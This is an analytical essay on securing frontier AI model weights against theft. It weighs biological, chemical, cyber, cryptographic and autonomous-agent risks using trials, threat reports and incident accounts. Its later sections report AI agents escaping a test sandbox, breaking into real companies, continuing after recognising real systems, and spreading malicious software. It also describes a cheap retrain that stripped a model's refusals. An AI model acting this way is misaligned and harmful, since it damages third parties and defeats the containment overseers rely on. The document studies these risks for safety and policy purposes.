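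A criminal who steals weights to sell them has some reason to limit their spread at first. Every buyer gets a file as good as the seller's and can resell it, so the first sale creates a competitor. A sensible seller would look for one rich customer and promise never to sell to anyone else, though the customer could not check that promise. Extortion, however, could make the weights public. Ransomware gangs often steal a company's files, demand payment and publish the files if the company refuses, partly so that the next victim takes the threat seriously. A gang could do the same with weights even if it had no interest in AI.

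Stolen weights would spread most directly if the thief were an insider who wanted everyone to have the model. Such a person would need no buyer and would have no reason to keep the copy scarce. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were both close to this, although the leakers probably did not work for the developers.

### What each later holder needs

Not everyone could use stolen weights if a thief published them, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Developers of the newest closed models don't disclose their size, but RAND's figure of terabytes for GPT-4 gives a rough guide. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of eleven data-centre processors with 192 gigabytes each, which is typical of the best chips sold in 2025. Sixteen processors, or two standard servers, would leave room for the calculations. If each processor rented for $4 an hour, the model would cost $64 an hour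 to run, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use.

That is too much for most hobbyists, but a criminal syndicate, which in RAND's scheme can spend up to $1 million on one operation, could easily afford it. Someone who needed only 50 hours would pay $3,200. Users can also compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. Cutting the file to a quarter of its size would let it fit on about four of these processors, with some loss of quality. Money is therefore a fairly weak barrier for a group with a serious plan. Such a group may have more trouble finding a cloud company that will rent it the servers without questioning how it will use them.

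| Holder | Hardware | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| State that stole the weights | Its own data centres | Engineers who can rebuild any missing software |
| Criminal group that stole or bought them | Rented or hijacked servers | A few experienced engineers, who may have to work out the architecture |
| Person who downloads a published copy | Rented servers, or fewer processors for a compressed copy | Ability to follow instructions, once someone has released working software |
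| Customer of a criminal who runs the model as a service | Any computer with an internet connection | Ability to use a chatbot |

Using stolen weights takes less skill as copies spread, because only one person has to solve each technical problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about safeguards, noting that once someone has retrained an open model for malicious use, they can share the altered version. It also links the risk from frontier open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors, which is consistent with the cost of the hardware needed to run them. That cost protects the public less if a criminal runs the model and sells access to it, because the customers would need almost no hardware or skill. Police could still end the service by seizing the servers, provided the criminal had kept no other copy.

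### An illustrative calculation

The chance that stolen weights become public depends on who steals them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance that a state steals a developer's weights, and that a stolen copy held by a state has a 10% chance of leaking to the public while the model is still unusually dangerous. State theft then adds 5% × 10% = 0.5% a year to the chance of a public copy. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that criminals steal the weights and publish them. In this example, criminals are twice as likely as states to be the source of a public copy, even though states are five times as likely to steal the weights.

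Together the two routes give a risk of about 1.5% a year, or roughly 7% over five years. Security that stopped all criminals but no states would cut the yearly risk to 0.5%. Stopping states too would remove only the remaining 0.5%, probably at much greater cost. On these numbers, a developer concerned only with public spread should reach SL3 before paying for SL5.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 10% chance that a state's copy leaks. If the chance were 20%, both routes would matter equally. A 2% chance of a leak each year adds up to about 10% over five years if there is only one holder. If ten agencies, contractors and allied governments each had a copy and independently ran the same yearly risk, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be about 64%. If an equally capable open model appeared after one year, only leaks in the first year would count, and a single holder's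 chance of leaking would be 2%.

The calculation also leaves out private transfers. A state that gave its copy to one armed group would not raise the chance of a public leak, but it might do more harm than a leak that mostly reached curious hobbyists. There is also no good way to estimate how often states lose or share what they steal. Even very secretive agencies sometimes fail to protect their files. The NSA lost EternalBlue, and in 2017 WikiLeaks published hacking tools that an employee had taken from the CIA. But we know about these cases because the secrets got out. Nobody outside the agencies can count the stolen files that have stayed secret for decades, so the true rate could be well above or well below 10%.

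## What makes a capability dangerous to spread: biological and chemical weapons

The third premise of the argument applies only to abilities that become more dangerous as more people hold them, so applying it requires a way to identify those abilities. Biological weapons are the standard example. Anthropic observes that every safety framework published by a frontier AI company mentions biological risk.

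### A test for dangerous capabilities

A capability is dangerous to spread if expected harm rises with the number of people who can use it without restriction, even after counting the better defence that wider use makes possible. A rough formula separates the parts:

expected harm = N × w × s × H × (1 − d)

N is the number of unrestricted holders, w is the share of them who would attempt mass harm, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. H is the damage a successful attempt would do if nobody defended against it, and d is the fraction of that damage that defenders prevent. Spreading the capability raises N, but it may also raise d because some new holders work on defence. If d rises fast enough to cancel the rise in N, the capability fails the test, and nonproliferation is not a reason to guard it.

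Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of people with the capability increases from 100 to 10,000, and that the newcomers are as likely to attempt an attack as the original 100. Attempts would then increase a hundredfold. To keep total harm from rising, defenders would have to stop 99% of the damage that used to get past them.

Defence against a contagious disease is unlikely to improve that quickly. Covid-19 spread around the world in weeks, whereas the first vaccines took about a year. Defenders also have little need for stolen weights, since a developer can give vetted laboratories access to a hosted model. That access is still uneven. Anthropic says that its public model, Fable 5, redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model and is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. Such restrictions hinder defenders, but a drug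 company is very unlikely to get around them by running a stolen copy.

Chemical weapons pass the test less clearly. A nerve agent doesn't spread from person to person, so the damage depends on how much the attacker can make and deliver. More holders still means more attacks, but each attack can do only limited harm, unlike a pandemic. For this reason, thezvi would concentrate on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and regards a chemical attack as terrible but a much smaller threat. Research has also prioritized biology, the subject of all the main trials of AI assistance.

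### How few attackers it would take

The best-known version of this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could build an atomic bomb from household materials. Bostrom argued that every large population contains a few people who would cause mass destruction out of ideology, hatred or greed, even if they suffered greatly for it. They pose little danger while a bomb requires the resources of a state, but if anyone could make one, a tiny fraction of the population would be enough to destroy cities.

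If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a group of 100 people with access to one has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including someone who would use it. The chance rises to 63% for a group of a million, and a group of ten million almost certainly includes at least one such person. Bostrom thought that a world in that position might have to accept extremely intrusive policing to survive. Securing model weights is a much milder measure, which is part of the appeal of acting before the means have spread.

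But very few people in history have been both willing and able. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and used it in a 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground that killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that their sender was a government scientist who worked on anthrax. In the formula, w and s have both been small, and the people who scored high on one have mostly scored low on the other.

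Part of the explanation may be that competence used to take years of training. Someone who spends a decade becoming a virologist has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. If a model supplied the competence in a few months, these safeguards would weaken, and the historical record would be a poor guide to what followed. The change would also take time to show up in the record. thezvi expects that, because so few people want to carry out such an attack, nobody will do so until well after AI has made it possible for some of them.

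Still, the objection limits what Bostrom's reasoning can prove. Nobody knows whether one person in a million or one in a billion would be willing to use a weapon of mass destruction, and his conclusion holds only if such a weapon is easy to make. Whether AI makes biological weapons easier to make, and for whom, is an empirical question.

### Known agents, new agents and who would steal for them

A model could help a novice reproduce a known agent, one that scientists have already made or studied, or help an expert team create a new one. Reproducing a known agent mostly means following published work. A novice lacks the background to find the right instructions, put them in order and notice mistakes, so a model could serve as a tutor. An expert team already has the laboratory skills but needs ideas and specialist judgement that nobody has published.

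Novices are numerous, but each has a very small chance of success. Someone who can't follow a laboratory protocol alone is also unlikely to break into a data centre and steal the weights. So for known agents, the thefts to worry about are those that spread the weights to others, either by criminals who sell them or by insiders who publish them. RAND's security level 3 is designed to stop criminal groups and individual insiders, so it addresses most of those routes.

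A state with a secret weapons programme could steal the weights and have its own scientists use them to develop a new biological or chemical agent, without ever sharing them. In other cases, a state's secrecy limits the harm from a theft, but it would not prevent this use. Stopping intelligence services from stealing the weights requires security level 4 or 5.

Anthropic draws a similar line in its own risk assessments, assuming that well-resourced groups gain little from AI when making known weapons because they could make them anyway. thezvi mostly rejects this, because making a difficult task much easier matters even for people who could eventually have managed it. That seems right in marginal cases. A group that needs five years to produce a weapon may run out of money, lose its resolve or be discovered before it finishes, and might avoid this if the work took only one year.

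thezvi also sets out the estimates in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for new weapons. Anthropic gives each capable actor a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19, and each success a 5% to 20% chance per decade of deliberate or accidental release. These figures multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that thezvi reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are what they give for about ten actors.

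At the high end, a hundred such actors instead of ten would raise the risk from 2% to about 18% a decade. This meets the test for a dangerous capability, because the increase comes almost entirely from the number of holders. The inputs are guesses, though, and thezvi thinks several are too low. A 1% to 10% chance of an attempt seems low for a large state that expects to succeed. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but secretly built an enormous programme, and anthrax escaped from one of its plants in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

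### What a hackathon in 2023 did and did not test

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They recruited 17 people around Boston, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play terrorists trying to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, which makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

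Each participant made openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight model: Meta's own release and a version that hobbyists had retrained to ignore its safety training. Meta's release refused almost every time, while the retrained version nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful. Nobody assembled a complete plan in the one to three hours available, although one person came close. The organisers then tested the retrained version themselves and found that it could supply every piece of information on their checklist to someone able to recognise its errors.

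Critics soon pointed out that the hackathon had no comparison group using only the internet. Participants could search the web as well as use the model, so the hackathon didn't measure uplift, the increase in someone's chance of success over what other tools would give them. Gopal and colleagues had compiled their checklist from public sources, and they acknowledged that someone with enough technical skill could work out several routes from those sources.

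It is much better evidence for the premise about controls. Retraining the model to drop its refusals cost about $200, while the computing for its original training cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million. Extra training on virology papers cost another $20 and made no appreciable difference. Whether removing the refusals helps someone build a weapon depends on how useful the model's answers are.

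### Controlled trials on screens and at the bench

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) added the missing comparison group by comparing novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

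That is a large effect, but every task was on a computer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resemble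 making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
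|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core completion the team had assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main measure. They helped with growing cells, where participants with models succeeded about six days sooner, although the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among those who attended regularly. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis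 after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight than the analysis they had planned.

How the novices used the models helps explain the gap with the computer tests. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because much of the work is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and novices had trouble spotting the errors. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models used them and their opinion of them fell, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

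The result is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it doesn't show that uplift was zero. So few participants completed the core tasks that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time. The laboratory was also fully equipped, and the tasks were separate and in places simpler than those in a real project, so even the successful participants had not shown that they could run a whole project. However, the trial may understate uplift, because the models date from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a worst case for frontier models.

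For nonproliferation, whether a model lets people do something they couldn't do before matters more than whether it multiplies their chance of success by 1.4. If a novice's chance of building a weapon is one in a billion, raising it by 40% leaves it negligible. A jump from practically impossible to difficult would matter, but a trial in which only a handful of people succeed in each group is poorly suited to detecting it.

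There is less evidence on trained scientists, and none of it comes from a controlled laboratory trial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in 2026, describes a test in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable. This is a sizeable gain among the people best able to act on it, though the test again measured only written plans.

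### Anthropic's decision to assume the threshold was crossed

In August 2026, according to Webull, a brokerage that carries company news, Anthropic said it was now acting as though its models had crossed the threshold at which they could significantly help people trying to make, obtain or use known chemical or biological weapons. This extended a precaution Anthropic took in May 2025, when it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would give such help to people with basic technical training.

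A company may act as though a model has crossed a threshold without having measured that it has. Hong and colleagues asked whether the evidence proved a benefit, and on the main measure it didn't. Anthropic concluded that the evidence on its newer models couldn't rule out a dangerous benefit, and the two findings can both be right. A developer has good reason to prefer Anthropic's standard when a mistake could kill a great many people, but a decision made on that standard adds little to the evidence about what novices can do.

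For new weapons, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the relevant threshold. When it released Mythos 5 earlier in the year, it said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Next Web notes that Anthropic had meanwhile reworded the threshold to cover models that can stand in for scarce human experts, rather than models that significantly help. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the older wording. A thief would get the version without safeguards, so Anthropic's statement about significant help is probably more informative for weight security than its conclusion about the threshold.

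### Cases from real accounts

The first published cases of apparent biological misuse appeared in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report that also covers the ShinyHunters thefts, lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of harm. In one case, someone asked for help making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls the report the industry's first known admission of an overlap between AI misuse and the development of biological weapons.

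News outlets disagree about how far the users had gone. The Washington Examiner describes scientific researchers who used the models to develop biological weapons, while ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) refers to research that could have led to such weapons. The second description is safer because much legitimate virology involves studying what makes a virus dangerous, and a transcript may not show how the person intends to use the answer.

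If the users were scientists, the cases are more relevant to the expert route than to the novice one. They suggest that some trained people will put dangerous questions to a commercial service that monitors its users, which is slight evidence that w is above zero among people for whom s is not negligible. They don't measure uplift, since nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic adds that none of these users had access to a Fable or Mythos model, so the cases also don't show what its strongest models would have contributed. Anthropic would not have seen any of this activity if the same people had been running a stolen copy.

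### Guarding the physical steps instead

Many biologists think the emphasis on information is misplaced. A person who knows what to do still has to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and carry out delicate work that people normally learn from a teacher. Scientists call the ability to do such work tacit skill, because it is hard to write down. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and money and still failed to make effective biological weapons. The bench trial supports the same view. Its novices worked in a laboratory that was already paid for and stocked, with help from models that had outscored experts on written tests, and almost none of them completed the work.

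Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit skill as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined amateur can do difficult practical chemistry. It is weaker evidence about viruses, because living material can fail in ways a beginner cannot see.

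The best support for Brent and McKelvey may come from the control group in the bench trial. Five people with almost no experience, no teacher and no AI completed all three core tasks in eight weeks of half-days. More than half the group managed to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. A lack of tacit skill slows novices down and stops most of them, but it does not seem to stop them all.

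If the physical steps are the real constraint, governments could guard those and worry less about model weights. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it, and a group of leading suppliers has done so since 2009. An international treaty already requires governments to declare and control the main ingredients of chemical weapons. Such measures work whether the attacker got the instructions from a stolen model, a downloadable one or a textbook. They also apply to people who need no AI, whom securing model weights would not stop. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the skills to assemble an influenza virus.

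These controls have gaps. Many countries leave DNA screening voluntary, so a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Some of the hackathon participants also got advice from the altered model on avoiding the checks. Screening compares orders with known threats, so it is weakest against new ones. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the software that suppliers used. The suppliers updated it and now catch most of them, but a sufficiently original design might not resemble any known threat. A state programme can also avoid these controls by making its own DNA and training its own staff.

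Physical controls, such as screening, and weight security partly substitute for each other because both reduce the expected harm from the same attacks. If screening stopped 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, securing weights would prevent only a tenth as much harm as it would without screening. Better physical controls therefore weaken the case for very expensive security where the danger is a novice copying a known agent. They weaken it much less where the danger is an expert team making something new, which is also where the thieves are hardest to stop.

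## Cyberattack and autonomous operation as harder cases

Cyberattack differs from biology, where people who want to cause mass harm are very rare and defences improve slowly. Thousands of people already break into computers for a living, so w, the share of new holders who would misuse the ability, is far higher. But victims can repair the damage from most attacks, and a model that finds a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's maker, who can then remove it for everyone. The danger of spreading cyber ability therefore depends mostly on d, the fraction of the damage that defenders prevent, and on how fast they can raise it.

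There is plenty of evidence that w is high. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic had first documented largely autonomous attacks in November 2025, in a campaign it suspected was state-run. By the following summer, it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including people working alone. These attackers all used Anthropic's ordinary models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

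### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates two skills an attacker needs. The first is finding a vulnerability, such as a place where a program mishandles its memory. The second is developing an exploit, which means working out the exact input that uses the vulnerability to take control of the machine. Finding vulnerabilities helps attackers and defenders about equally, but developing exploits helps attackers more, because defenders can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Defenders can still use a working exploit to identify which flaws are urgent.

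Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, worried the company because of its ability to develop exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the model could turn individual flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack. They call this one of the main reasons for not releasing the model generally. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check the claims independently, and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

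The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it a step up from earlier frontier models in a field that was already improving quickly, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The tests included simulated multi-step attacks. Once someone had given Mythos Preview a way in, it could attack a small, poorly defended system by itself. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes the institute's researchers as saying they "cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests are therefore limited evidence about the risk to a power grid or a large bank, though many hospitals and town councils probably resemble the weaker targets. Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

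### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the first members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

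By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. In October it moved to a wider scheme, outlined in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Security professionals now apply for one of three tiers of access, with fewer blocking filters than ordinary customers face.

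These defenders don't need a copy of the weights because they send their code to a model that Anthropic runs. The project therefore raises d without changing N, the number of unrestricted holders. This weakens the objection that guarding a cyber-capable model deprives defenders of it, though the objection still has some force for defenders who don't qualify, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Wider access also creates more accounts for criminals to hijack, although a developer can cancel a stolen access key. In one case from Anthropic's threat report, an attacker stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

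### How long a stolen copy stays dangerous

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws that no earlier model could. Defenders get access first and fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. A thief who takes the weights on the first day has 10,000 flaws to exploit. A thief who takes them a year later has 625, and one who takes them after two years has about 39. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws every three months instead, a thief who takes the weights after a year still has about 6,600. Keeping the weights safe for a year therefore removes 94% of their value to an attacker in the first case and 34% in the second.

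How quickly flaws are fixed is harder to measure than how quickly they are found. Anthropic's total of more than 10,000 serious flaws is the number its partners found, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix.

Publishing a fix doesn't end the danger either. Attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was, then attack machines that don't have it, including equipment that never receives updates. Anthropic's threat report lists this kind of attack among the ways criminals now use AI. In an earlier case, attackers used the EternalBlue exploit on machines whose owners hadn't installed an available fix.

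Many attackers don't need new software flaws. Anthropic judged that AI helps them more by speeding up every stage of an attack than by writing exploits in bulk. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate scanned 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The affiliate used these and stolen access tokens for the programming site GitHub to break into the systems of most of its confirmed victims. Repairing software does little against such attacks, but ordinary hosted models were enough to carry them out, so the attacks are a weak reason to steal a stronger model.

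The cyber argument still supports a shorter period of strong protection than the biological one. Knowing how to make a dangerous virus will be as harmful in ten years as it is today, unless medicine catches up. A model's advantage in finding software flaws shrinks as defenders fix the ones it can find and as rivals reach the same level. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* predicts that such abilities will be widely accessible "within months". If so, the weights of a cyber-capable model need very strong protection for perhaps a year or two, and much less after that.

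A developer can't recover the cost of a highly secure data centre after a year, but it can keep its newest model there and move each older model to cheaper protection once that model's advantage has gone. Staff who work on older models would then avoid the delays and restrictions of higher security. This works only if the older model has no other dangerous ability, which is far from certain, because the same general reasoning skill may also have made it better at biology.

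### The encryption warning of December 2026

An AI discovery about encryption shows how long the limited period can be. Encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as the public knows, impractical to reverse. A customer and a bank can agree on a secret key over an open connection because an eavesdropper would have to reverse such a calculation to learn the key. Engineers have spent years preparing to replace today's methods with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should withstand a future quantum computer.

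On 2 December 2026, the NSA told the owners of American national security systems to speed up their encryption upgrades immediately. It disclosed that frontier AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA had named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

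Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and declined to publish their methods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

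It is unclear how serious the discovery is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the weaknesses break any standard completely or only undermine some assumptions behind it. He distinguishes the discovery from research Anthropic published days earlier, which raised theoretical doubts about two of the new post-quantum methods but broke neither. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects guesses from outsiders. One expert inferred from the NSA's advice that the target was a widely used family of 256-bit elliptic curves. Another had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to carry out. Nobody has confirmed either account.

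Even if Anthropic and OpenAI lock up the documents that describe the attack, someone who stole the model's weights could give it the same problem and might rediscover the attack. The thief would have an advantage over the original researchers, because the government has now announced that there is an attack to find. Reproducing the work might still take expert guidance and a great deal of computing. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact timing secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the model needed an afternoon or several months.

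A weakness of this kind also takes far longer to repair than an ordinary software flaw. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order in June gave American agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. The NSA warns that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware and may need replacing. No repair can protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded. If the service learns to read them in 2028, it can read what people sent in 2026, so the weights need protection until those secrets stop mattering.

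This makes the discovery a clearer case for nonproliferation than ordinary flaw-finding. Most defenders don't need to know how the attack works because they only have to switch to the new standards. Each additional party that has the method therefore adds risk but almost no protection. A state with an archive of intercepted traffic has the most to gain from stealing the weights, and it could do the damage in secret without passing them on. Stopping such a state requires security level 4 or 5, as does stopping one that wants a new biological agent.

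On the other hand, two laboratories separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that any developer with a comparable model could find them too. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Its foreign counterparts may have known too, in which case they would gain little from a theft. Security can delay but not prevent the spread of a mathematical fact that others are about to discover, and the delay helps only if organisations use it to replace their encryption.

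### What theft adds to an autonomous system

An autonomous agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A stolen copy has the same weights as the original, so it is no more capable, but it may run with fewer controls. A developer normally tests agents on isolated machines, records what they do, and can shut all of them down at once. A thief may lack these controls or not use them, and may not want to stop an agent that is doing damage.

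In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and had then broken into Hugging Face's production systems. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that about 700 agents had taken part. This is the most prominent example of what agents can do, but no weights had been stolen. The agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, in a test OpenAI had set up.

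The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found in that review, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic had asked each model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company and had told it that it had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open.

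| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, reaching several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the systems were real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software on a public site for programmers, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour | Considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
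| An internal test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, so the conditions were close to those of a stolen copy. The tests are probably the best available evidence of what a frontier agent might do for a careless operator. They are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they are inclined to do, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had misinformed them about where they were. But an operator with stolen weights could easily give equally bad instructions.

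A thief would differ most from Anthropic in how they responded afterwards. Anthropic didn't notice the problem until late July, although the earliest incidents dated from April, but it stopped all its cyber tests the day it noticed and contacted the affected organisations. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything, and they might never have learned of the break-in if a thief had been running the model. A thief could also train away whatever led the test model to stop.

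These cases, in which two leading developers accidentally let agents break into other people's systems, also support the objection that better containment may be a more urgent use of money than protection against thieves. Developers don't always have to choose, though, because an isolated network and a physical limit on outgoing data hinder both an agent trying to get out and an intruder trying to steal the weights. But those measures protect other people only if the developer also applies them to its test machines. Anthropic ran these tests on separate equipment with no access to its sensitive systems, but the agents could still reach the internet.

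### Why self-replication stopped being an automatic trigger

Self-replication was once a standard worry about autonomous systems. A model that self-replicates copies its own weights to new computers, runs the copies and keeps them supplied with computing power, without human help. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the stronger ASL-3 protections for a model that showed early signs of this ability. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that trigger with a checkpoint. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up preparation of stronger safeguards, but the safeguards aren't automatically required.

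The change makes sense because the ability to replicate is a poor measure of how much harm a model could do. A model that could copy itself but was bad at everything else would resemble a computer worm, which is expensive to clean up but familiar. It would also be unusually easy to deprive of computing power. At the rental prices used earlier, each copy of a two-terabyte model would need about $46,000 worth of computing a month, and a copy that couldn't earn or steal that much would stop when the bill came due. During the test in which Mythos 5 published its malicious software, it tried and failed several times to get money for a phone number, then found a free email service that let it register without one.

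Replication matters more when a model has other dangerous abilities, because it keeps those abilities available. Police who arrest a thief can normally seize the servers running the stolen model, but if the model has already paid for servers elsewhere and copied itself there, neither the police nor the thief can recall it. Today's agents are far better at breaking into computers than those of 2024, so they are more likely to be able to steal the computing power to run copies. That is a reason to take the checkpoint seriously, but the strength of the security should still depend on what the copies could do.

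### Reckless and malicious operators

A malicious operator intends harm, while a reckless one causes it by taking too little care in pursuit of something else, such as money or an interesting experiment. This distinction affects how risk grows with the number of people who hold the weights. A hundred holders are very unlikely to include one of the rare people who would deliberately cause a catastrophe. But if one in twenty would leave a powerful agent running without proper containment, a hundred holders are almost certain (99.4%) to include at least one such operator. Recklessness therefore becomes a problem with far fewer holders, although each case will usually do less damage because nobody is trying to make it worse.

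For cyberattack, the evidence of malicious use is much stronger than the evidence of accidents, since criminals and spies already use hosted models to steal from people and spy on them. For autonomous operation, the best-documented cases instead come from companies that meant no harm but trusted their test environments too much. Malicious cases are rare and have so far been ineffective. In 2023, an anonymous user told an agent built on GPT-4 to destroy humanity, and it did little more than post on Twitter.

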